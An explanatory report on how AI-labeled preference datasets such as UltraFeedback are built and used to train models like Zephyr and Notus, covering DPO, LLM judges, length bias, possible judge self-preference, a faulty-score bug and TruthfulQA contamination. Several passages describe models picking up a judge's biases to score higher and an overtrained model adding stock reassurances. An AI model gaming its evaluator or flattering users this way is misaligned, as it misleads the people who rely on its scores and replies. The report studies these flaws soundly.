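# Preference datasets labeled by AI: how UltraFeedback and its successors are built, how they compare with human feedback, and what goes wrong when related models write, label and judge

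## What preference data is and how models came to label it

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Developers use these pairs late in training a chat model, when it can already write fluently, to steer it toward answers people prefer. Paid human labelers produced the first large collections. Since 2023, language models have labeled most open collections by scoring or comparing the responses, a practice called AI feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, the best known of these collections.

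Cost drove much of the shift from human to model labeling. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $300 per thousand for crowdworkers' choices on 10,000 pairs, and $6 per thousand for choices from commercial language models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) still give the expense of human annotation as the reason for using a model, and they name Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 as open chat models trained on data labeled this way.

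### One preference pair

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair of responses to a prompt asking for help in understanding US presidential elections. The chosen response is "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The rejected response cites a government website and explains the Electoral College over two paragraphs, but it puts the total at 270 electors and the number needed to win at 250. The true figures are 538 and 270.

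People wrote this example by hand to test honesty. Bai and colleagues ran it through automatic scorers they had trained on crowdworkers' choices, and the scorers rated the false answer much higher. Any labeler, human or model, can rate fluent, detailed text above honest text if it does not check facts.

A preference pair usually doesn't record why the chosen response was preferred or how much better it is. Bai and colleagues let workers state how strong their preference was, but used this only to discard the weakest comparisons and counted the rest equally.

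### From pairs to a trained model

Training for chat usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers give the model prompts with good responses and adjust its weights so that it assigns those responses a higher probability. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this method doesn't distinguish serious departures from the example, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a harmless synonym. SFT also needs somebody to write the good responses, and comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one.

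To learn from comparisons, developers commonly train a reward model, a language model with a final layer that gives any response a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is about 73%. A difference of 3 raises this to 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would again give 73%, since only the difference counts. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more.

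The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has one hidden quality and that labelers report it with some noise. It does not separate quality from a labeler's habits, so if the labeler regularly picks the longer answer, the estimated quality r rises with length.

Reinforcement learning then uses the score as a reward. The chat model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the chat model's weights toward higher-scoring text. The goal includes a penalty:

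maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from the end of SFT. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its text close to what the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. When people provide the labels, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

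Best-of-n sampling is a simpler use of the same reward model and doesn't change any weights. The SFT model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Dubois and colleagues tested it in *AlpacaFarm* with n = 1,024 and human labels, measuring win rate, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers a model's response to a reference response. When crowdworkers compared responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the SFT model had a win rate of 44 percent, best-of-n 51 percent and PPO 55 percent. Best-of-n also increased the average response length, from 278 to 570 characters with n at only 16.

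Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the penalized goal above:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Because Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference, and a loss on the chat model alone remains:

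loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the sigmoid is 0.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises the sigmoid only to 0.53, so the model can change a lot before the loss flattens out. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

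In its pure form, DPO uses on-policy data, which are responses written by the model being trained. Anyone who uses a public dataset trains on other models' responses instead. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues address this by running SFT on the chosen responses first. The model then learns to imitate the models that wrote the dataset's responses before it learns anything from the labels.

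### From human labelers to GPT-4

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the labelers closely and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent. Evaluators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using the comparisons to the human reference summaries 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times its size.

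Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which Bai and colleagues described in 2022, covers open conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful response, and in another they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one. The helpfulness part has about 118,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Human labels are a loose standard for judging models, since the workers' choices matched the researchers' own only about 63 percent of the time and often favored responses with broken web links.

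Two papers from December 2022 used models for parts of this work, one to write prompts and the other to do some of the judging. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, asked it for new ones, had it answer them, and discarded near-duplicates. This produced about 52,000 instructions, which they then used to train GPT-3 itself. In a check of 200 examples, 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were acceptable. The training still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen tasks that measures word overlap with reference answers.

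A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had the stronger text-davinci-003 produce a similar set for under $500 and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on it to make Alpaca. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca also picked up text-davinci-003's style. Taori and colleagues noticed that both models gave shorter answers than ChatGPT.

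In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. The model had to answer (A) or (B), and its probabilities for the two letters became the label, so a pair could be labeled 80 to 20 instead of all or nothing. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and called the procedure "RL from AI Feedback". Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than its RLHF counterparts. When trained for too long, it began to add stock reassurances to its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

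Dubois and colleagues built *AlpacaFarm* as a cheap stand-in for crowdworkers, so that researchers could test training methods before paying for human labels. It uses 13 simulated annotators, made from OpenAI models with varied prompts. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, against 66 percent for another crowdworker. For training, Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The simulation ranked training methods almost exactly as human data did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The labels did less well as training data for a finished product. When crowdworkers judged the outputs, a PPO model had a win rate of 55 percent if trained with human labels, 50 percent with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and 43 percent with the deliberately noisy labels. The SFT model that all three started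 from had a win rate of 44 percent.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) released *UltraFeedback* in October 2023. They wanted a dataset with the scale of AI feedback and a wider range of topics than earlier efforts, and had GPT-4 score four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. In the same month, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used it to train *Zephyr*, the first widely adopted model trained on such data. They started with Mistral 7B, ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, and then ran DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, and no step used human annotation. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times as large and was trained with extensive human feedback, scored 6.86.

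### Models as evaluators

In the Zephyr experiment, GPT-4 scored the training data and then graded the resulting model. A language model that does either job is called an LLM judge. Some benchmarks use LLM judges because open-ended requests have no answer key and human evaluation is slow and expensive. Paying crowdworkers to evaluate one model once on the *AlpacaFarm* prompts cost $242. Two benchmarks with LLM judges matter most for what follows.

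AlpacaEval takes its 805 prompts from *AlpacaFarm*, which drew them from five public test sets. The model under test and a baseline model each answer every prompt. The judge receives both answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so three prompts at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give 60 percent, and the baseline against itself gets 50 percent. The first version used text-davinci-003 as the baseline, which made Zephyr's 90.6 percent possible. The later version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Its scores are much lower and can't be compared with those from the first version.

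In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the benchmark's judge model favored long answers. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9 percent of comparisons against its own normal answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3 percent. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

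*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a harder test drawn from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and need for expert knowledge, and the researchers kept 500, mostly technical problems. By default GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and a run costs about $20. It writes its own solution first, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It compares each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favor the answer in a particular position, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

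Li and colleagues checked whether this judge favored its own maker's models. Compared with human votes, it placed OpenAI's models slightly higher on average and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Averaging in verdicts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the gap. The overall ranking of 20 models still matched Chatbot Arena's closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A correlation like that mostly reflects large differences between strong and weak models, so it could stay high even if the judge raised the score of any one related model by a few points.

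### Four jobs

Making and testing a model with preference data involves four jobs. A prompt writer supplies the requests, a generator writes the responses, a labeler decides which response is better, and an evaluator scores the finished model. The projects above filled them very differently:

| Project | Prompt writer | Generator | Labeler | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users | OpenAI models and Reddit users | Hired people | Hired people |
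| HH, Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Constitutional AI (harmlessness), Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers and an Anthropic model | Anthropic model | Anthropic model | Crowdworkers |
| AlpacaFarm simulation, Dubois and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned LLaMA 7B | OpenAI models | OpenAI models, with crowdworkers as a check |
| Zephyr's DPO stage, Tunstall and colleagues | Public collections | 17 models, GPT-4 among them | GPT-4 | GPT-4 on the chat benchmarks |

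The rest of this report examines what changes when one model, or one family of models, does several of these jobs. If GPT-4's labels favor traits unrelated to quality, Zephyr can pick up those traits in training and then score higher when GPT-4 evaluates it. The chat scores alone cannot show how much of Zephyr's gain comes from this effect. Some of the gain probably has another source, because Zephyr also led the other 7B models on four multiple-choice tests that use no judge. Tunstall and colleagues note, however, that those tests do not directly measure conversational quality.

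Comparing a model's judgments with people's does not settle whether models favor their relatives either. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated evaluators, all OpenAI models, gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79 percent where crowdworkers gave it 70, and ChatGPT 61 percent where crowdworkers gave it 53. These higher rates are not clear evidence of favoritism, because the opponent, text-davinci-003, was also an OpenAI model, and the same evaluators gave OpenAI's older text-davinci-001 only 24 percent, below the crowdworkers' 33.

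## Collecting prompts, responses and scores: how UltraFeedback was built

UltraFeedback contains much more than the preference pairs that Zephyr's developers took from it. Each prompt has four responses, and each response has four scores with written reasons, plus a critique. Cui and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, began by listing what people need from a chat model: it should follow instructions, be helpful, tell the truth, and be honest about what it doesn't know. They chose prompts that test these qualities, told the responding models to show them, and had GPT-4 score every response on all four.

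### Prompts from six public collections

| Source | Kind of prompt | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception | All |
| FalseQA | Questions that assume something false | All |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that ChatGPT rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | Requests from the dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote | 10,000 |
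| ShareGPT | Requests that people typed into ChatGPT and later shared | 20,000 |
| FLAN | Older language-processing tasks, such as translation, recast as instructions | 3,000 that call for step-by-step reasoning, plus 10 from each task in three other subsets |

TruthfulQA and FalseQA contain questions that often lead models to make false statements, so they separate truthful models from careless ones. Both are small, so most of the 24,000 prompts that don't come from the three middle sources are from FLAN, where drawing ten prompts per task kept the largest tasks from dominating. The total is 63,967 prompts, none with follow-up turns, which Cui and colleagues attribute to limited time and budget.

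They also removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words with the test prompts of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct or UltraChat, which they planned to use for evaluation. They did not check other benchmarks thoroughly and advised anyone using the dataset to do so.

UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, from the start. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, trained a model on UltraFeedback before researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out. Argilla then warned that the TruthfulQA scores of both its model and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. Zephyr led the other 7B models on four multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, but its TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence of a real gain than the other three.

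### Seventeen models write the responses

Cui and colleagues used 17 models. Three were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. Ten were built on Meta's LLaMA or Llama 2, namely Alpaca, Vicuna, two sizes of UltraLM, and three sizes each of WizardLM and Llama 2 Chat. The other four were MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B. They picked four different models at random to answer each prompt. This gave 255,864 responses, four fewer than a complete set would have. The responses average 305 tokens (word pieces), about three times the length of those in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

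The pool includes weak models because a labeler can only show a preference when responses differ in quality. It includes several sizes of the same model so that the same style appears in both good and bad responses, which makes style a poor guide to quality. If every Llama 2 response came from the 70-billion-parameter version and every WizardLM response from the 7-billion one, Llama 2 would usually win, and a reward model could learn to recognize its phrasing instead of learning what makes an answer good.

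The ratings that Cui and colleagues released show how far this worked:

| Family | Average GPT-4 rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 4.50, GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.48 |
| WizardLM | 70B 4.15, 13B 3.91, 7B 3.45 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B 3.92, 13B 3.80, 7B 3.41 |
| UltraLM | 65B 3.70, 13B 3.64 |

The WizardLM and Llama 2 Chat models have a range of scores, but OpenAI's two models are both at the top. Because the pool has no weak OpenAI model, an OpenAI style goes with high scores in this dataset. At least seven of the open models (Alpaca, Vicuna, both UltraLMs and all three WizardLMs) were trained on text written by OpenAI models, and their average scores range from 2.98 to 4.15. To the extent that they write like OpenAI's models, the style also appears in poorer answers, which partly offsets its association with high scores.

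When models are drawn at random, a hard prompt may go to models that can't handle it. One FLAN task is to translate from Oriya into Tamil. Falcon-40B and WizardLM-13B both produced gibberish and both got a 1. GPT-4 has to score the responses to a prompt like this, but they provide little or nothing to learn from.

System prompts, the background instructions a chat model receives before the user's request, added further variety. Cui and colleagues wrote one "principle" for each quality they wanted to encourage, and had GPT-4 write ten more based on each. Under the honesty principle, the model should use phrases such as "I guess" when it is unsure, while under the helpfulness principle it should provide positive, interesting and engaging content. Under another, for "verbalized calibration", it should end with its confidence as a percentage. For each response, the researchers picked a principle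 at random from a set that suited the source of the prompt, so even one model could answer in noticeably different ways.

The copy in Argilla's *principles*, part of its software library distilabel, has eleven principles each for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and one for calibration, for a total of 34. It also has eleven for harmlessness, which bring the total to 45, above the forty that Cui and colleagues mention.

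### How GPT-4 scores them

GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues used four techniques to make the ratings more reliable.

UltraFeedback split quality into separate aspects because a question about overall quality is vague, and a judge could weigh accuracy heavily in one case and tone in the next. It defined each score in writing so that a 3 would mean the same thing throughout. It put all four responses to a prompt into one request because GPT-4 can grade more harshly in one request than in another, which could reverse the order of two similar answers. It also required a short reason with every score, to tie the score to the written definitions.

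Scoring the answers to a prompt together makes the ratings better for comparing those answers with each other than for comparing answers across prompts. A middling answer may get a 4 beside three poor ones but a 3 beside better ones. This does little harm to preference pairs, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

The reasons GPT-4 gives may affect its scores less than they appear to. In the appendix's example, about the best time to take vitamin D, GPT-4 writes "Rating: 5" before its explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the number can't change it. Requiring reasons still leaves a record that people can check.

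The paper prints only the scale for instruction-following. The library distilabel, which reuses the scoring template of Cui and colleagues, has a scale for each aspect:

| Aspect | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Irrelevant | Meets the goal or the restrictions but not both, or meets both with slight deviations | Meets every requirement |
| Truthfulness | Entirely unreliable | Truthful overall, with some invention or misunderstanding | No invention |
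| Honesty | Confident and entirely wrong | "I don't know", or confident with minor errors, or unsure with significant ones | Correct and confident, or precise about its uncertainty |
| Helpfulness | Significant inaccuracies or fabrication | Accurate and useful | Accurate and in-depth, with "profound insights" |

These standards favor detailed answers whatever model applies them, and GPT-4 may also have its own preference for length. On the helpfulness scale, a correct and useful answer gets a 3, and it needs to be extensive to get a 4 or 5. If a correct one-line answer to a one-line question gets full marks on the other three aspects, its average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) / 4 = 4.5. A long, accurate answer to the same question can average 5.

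The aspects also overlap, because truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness all depend on whether the answer is correct. If GPT-4 mistakes a false statement for a true one, the error will probably raise three of the four scores, and averaging them won't cancel it.

The scales also lack a clear rule for scoring an honest answer that contains no information. In the earlier example about US presidential elections, one reply admits ignorance and the other explains the Electoral College with the wrong totals. "I don't know" earns a 3 for honesty, could earn a 5 for truthfulness because it invents nothing, and might get a 1 for following instructions. The wrong explanation might get 2, 3 and 5 on those aspects, and 2 for helpfulness, an average of 3. The honest reply would then need more than 3 for helpfulness to win. But the helpfulness scale has no level for an answer with no errors and no information,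 so GPT-4 has no clear guidance for the score that decides which reply wins.

The released data contains a similar conflict. One prompt asks for a paragraph about "your personal experience of being on stage". GPT-4 gave a 5 to MPT-30B-Chat, which invented a first-person memory with a racing heart and glaring lights, and a 3 to WizardLM-7B, which began by explaining that an AI has no such experiences. Many people would agree with GPT-4, since the request reads like a creative writing exercise, but someone who took the honesty standard literally could score WizardLM-7B higher.

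### A separate critique of each response

Cui and colleagues also wanted written feedback that could help a model improve, so they sent GPT-4 one response at a time and told it to act as a teacher. It had to point out weaknesses and suggest specific improvements, without adding new requirements or giving away the reference answer. It then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Each response has one critique, with an average length of 143 tokens.

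Unlike in the aspect ratings, GPT-4 sees each response alone here and writes its assessment before the score, so the assessment can influence the score. The critique template contains only the user's instruction and the answer, not the principle in the responding model's system prompt. If an answer ends in "Confidence: 80%" because of that principle, GPT-4 can't know this and may mark the answer down for an odd addition.

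A critique may also not match its score. Cui and colleagues trained a critique model, UltraCM, on this feedback, and show its critique of an answer to a word problem about a hotel bill. The answer counted a 17-hour stay as 13 hours and gave a saving of 530 pesos instead of 250. UltraCM identified the mistake and explained it well, but still scored the answer 6 out of 10. Argilla later found harsh critiques paired with overall scores of 10 in the original data, an error that the next section traces to its source.

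### Aspect scores against overall scores

Every response has two quality scores, the average of its four aspect scores and the overall score from its critique. The highest-scoring response often depends on which score is used. When Argilla switched from the overall scores to the averages, the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts.

To find out which works better, Cui and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 2 13B. Four responses make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 over the whole dataset, and they used 340,025 of these. The missing 11 percent are presumably ties. Their loss adds one term to the Bradley-Terry version:

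loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here m is the difference between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger m trains the reward model to separate the two responses' scores by a wider margin. If the reward model scores the better response 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.31 when m is 0 and 0.69 when m is 1, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly when GPT-4's ratings differ widely. For human preference data without such ratings, m is 0.

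They mixed UltraFeedback with three collections of human preferences, for about 750,000 pairs in all, and trained one reward model with the average aspect scores and another with the overall scores. They then measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred:

| Test set | Average of aspect scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to questions) | 65.2 percent | 62.0 percent |
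| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0 percent | 71.0 percent |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0 percent | 73.0 percent |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 73.7 percent | 73.6 percent |

Only WebGPT shows a clear difference. It is also the fairest of the four tests, because the human pairs in the training mixture came from the other three collections and probably taught both models most of what they needed for the matching tests. A third reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback's aspect scores, reached 65.1 percent on WebGPT, so the human data added almost nothing there.

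Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. Separate aspects may measure quality more precisely than one number, and scoring four responses together may keep GPT-4's standards consistent. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the aspect ratings have both advantages and the overall scores have neither. The two measures also differ in their scales and in whether GPT-4 gives the number before its reasoning. The faulty 10s may also have hurt the overall scores. A cleaner test would have GPT-4 rate the four aspects one response at a time, or give overall scores to four responses at once.

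Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a different method and found a smaller advantage for the aspect scores. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, they trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. The average rose from 56.8 to 61.0 with pairs based on the aspect scores and to 60.3 with pairs based on the overall scores, so either measure gave most of the benefit of UltraFeedback. The aspect scores did better mainly on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following, and slightly worse on coding.

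Ivison and colleagues have some independent evidence that rating separate aspects is useful. Tülu 2 scored 58.0 with HelpSteer, a dataset of only 9,270 pairs in which people rate several aspects of each response. It scored 58.1 with Anthropic's HH data, which has 17 times as many pairs but only a single choice for each. The two datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but GPT-4's consistency between runs cannot explain the result, because people did the rating.

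They also divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, which made little difference to the results. This suggests that a team on a budget should spend on careful scores before better generators. Even careful scores remain noisy, however. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes training a separate reward model, which agreed with only about 75 percent of UltraFeedback's orderings. Models usually did better on benchmarks when trained without the pairs it disputed.

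### OpenAI's models in most of the jobs

Four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, so GPT-4 wrote one of the responses for about 24 percent of prompts, or roughly 15,000. In those cases, GPT-4 rated its own response alongside three others. For about 43 percent of prompts, at least one response came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

GPT-4, the labeler, ranks first with an average rating of 4.498, just ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4.483. Bard is more than a third of a point behind. Favoritism toward OpenAI models could produce this ranking, but so could impartial judging, since GPT-4 was by most accounts the strongest model in the pool in 2023. Its small lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo might mean that GPT-4 gave no special credit to its own answers, or that it gave similar credit to a closely related model. The lead could also be small because both models often get 5s, which leaves little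 room for their averages to differ. Average ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities without some other measure of how good the responses were.

The scoring template gives GPT-4 the texts without the names of the models that wrote them, so any favoritism would have to come from something in the writing, such as a familiar tone or structure.

OpenAI models also had a part in earlier steps. GPT-4 wrote ten of every eleven principles for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. OpenAI models also wrote the 20,000 prompts from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, 31 percent of the total, and the 20,000 from ShareGPT are requests that people chose to send to ChatGPT. The prompts may therefore lean toward tasks that OpenAI's models handle well, which would raise those models' ratings even if GPT-4 judged every answer fairly.

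### Safety left out

Cui and colleagues deliberately added no prompts about safety, and warned that models trained on the dataset could still produce toxic or unethical text. None of the four aspects covers harm, so a clear, accurate answer to a dangerous request could get high marks on every scale, while a refusal would lose points for not following the instruction. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes the result as a value choice, since a dataset that marks one response as better has to favor either helpfulness or safety when the two conflict.

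The effect on trained models depends on their earlier training. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 on the two safety benchmarks that Ivison and colleagues used, and 91.9 after DPO on UltraFeedback's aspect scores. Training it instead on human votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the score to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and 58.1 with the 2024 votes.

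## Turning scores into pairs and finding the errors

DPO trains on pairs, but UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, with sixteen aspect scores and four overall scores. Binarization reduces these to one chosen and one rejected response. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the standard version, which was used to train Zephyr. The response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. Tunstall and colleagues preferred a random response to the worst one because it makes the pairs more varied and the two responses in each pair harder to tell apart. This version has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and researchers still use it, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

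### A worked example

The responses and scores in this example are invented. The prompt is "When and why did the Titanic sink?" Response A answers correctly in two sentences. B gives a detailed account over five paragraphs but includes a fabricated quotation attributed to the captain. C is vague, and D describes the 1997 film.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
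|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

A is the chosen response if we rank by the average, and B is if we rank by the overall score. When B is chosen, the standard recipe has a one in three chance of drawing A as the rejected response. DPO then trains the model toward B, which contains the made-up quotation, and away from A, which is accurate. Binarizing by the average could produce the same pair with the labels reversed.

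A's average score is 0.75 points higher than B's and 3 points higher than D's, but standard DPO treats both preferences the same. Four responses allow six comparisons, and only one is kept. If two responses tie for the top score, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the label doesn't show this either.

The label also doesn't show that A wins on truthfulness and honesty while B wins on helpfulness. A developer who cared only about instruction-following and helpfulness would prefer B, by 4.5 to 4. *CoPL* (2025), a paper on adapting models to individual users, uses a benchmark that Poddar and colleagues built from conflicts like this one. They treated each aspect as a separate user, so the "helpfulness" user always picks the response with the higher helpfulness score, and they dropped the pairs on which all users agreed. The binarized data gives a model only one winner to train on for each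 remaining pair.

### Bad responses with a score of 10

Argilla found the best-known error in UltraFeedback when its staff sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen response and noticed that some top-rated responses were poor. They compared GPT-4's critiques with the scores and found very negative critiques paired with an overall score of 10, the highest possible. They identified hundreds of cases at first, reported the bug to the dataset's developers, and later put the number at about 2,000.

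Argilla's account doesn't give the cause. GPT-4's text contradicts the recorded number, so the mistake probably happened when the number was extracted or stored, rather than in GPT-4's judgment. Reading a 1 as a 10 would produce this pattern, but that explanation is a guess.

This kind of error does a lot of damage in the standard recipe because no response can score above 10. In the example above, giving D a 10 instead of a 1 would make its answer about the film the chosen response, whichever response it was paired with. If the 2,000 cases all belong to different prompts, they affect about 3 percent of the dataset.

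Without waiting for a repair, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average aspect scores and used them to train Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model that otherwise follows Zephyr's recipe. This changed about half of the chosen responses, and the bug can explain only a small part of those changes. Most must come from ordinary disagreement between the two scores, as with A and B, or from ties.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
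|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Average of six other benchmarks | 51.27 | 52.65 |

Changing half of the chosen responses made surprisingly little difference. The gap on AlpacaEval is about seven of its 805 prompts, which could be chance. Notus did better on five of the six other benchmarks, by up to 2.6 points. The comparison can't separate the effects of fixing the faulty 10s and switching to the aspect scores, and Argilla left open which score would work better once the data was repaired. Ivison and colleagues later measured a small advantage for aspect scores, which suggests that the choice matters slightly.

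### Test questions in the training data

Cui and colleagues included all of TruthfulQA's questions in UltraFeedback. Zephyr and Notus were both trained on some of these questions, and their published results include TruthfulQA scores. This overlap, called contamination, is a problem because a benchmark is supposed to measure how a model handles questions it hasn't seen. A model trained on TruthfulQA's questions can score well without becoming more truthful about anything else.

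The labels make this worse. Cui and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's reference answers made it easier for GPT-4 to judge the responses. The chosen responses to these questions are therefore likely to agree with the benchmark's answer key, and DPO raises their probability.

TruthfulQA scores can rise without contamination. Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 67.4 by training it on StackExchange, a collection of web forum answers with no evident link to the benchmark. Zephyr's score may therefore include a real improvement, but nobody can separate it from the effect of training on the benchmark's questions.

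Removing the rows labeled as TruthfulQA doesn't remove all of its questions, because some also appear among the ShareGPT prompts. A search for shared runs of 13 words, which Cui and colleagues used for other benchmarks, can miss these. Many TruthfulQA questions are shorter than 13 words, so they need to be compared in full.

The Allen Institute for AI and Argilla each have a well-known cleaned version. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user YodelJudo names both and asks the developers of another model whether they had trained on the contaminated set. The Allen Institute's version keeps the standard pairs, which are based on overall scores, while Argilla's uses the average aspect scores. Removing test questions doesn't correct a faulty score of 10, so anyone who uses pairs based on overall scores has to check for that bug separately.

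Later collections can inherit these problems. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports a substantial overlap between UltraFeedback and the preference data for Tulu 3. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked the Tulu 3 data for contamination from 17 benchmarks before training on it. It found none for nine of them, but the rate was 0.61 percent for TruthfulQA, 1.24 percent for AlpacaEval and 2.72 percent for PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

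### Does the label hide a choice about safety?
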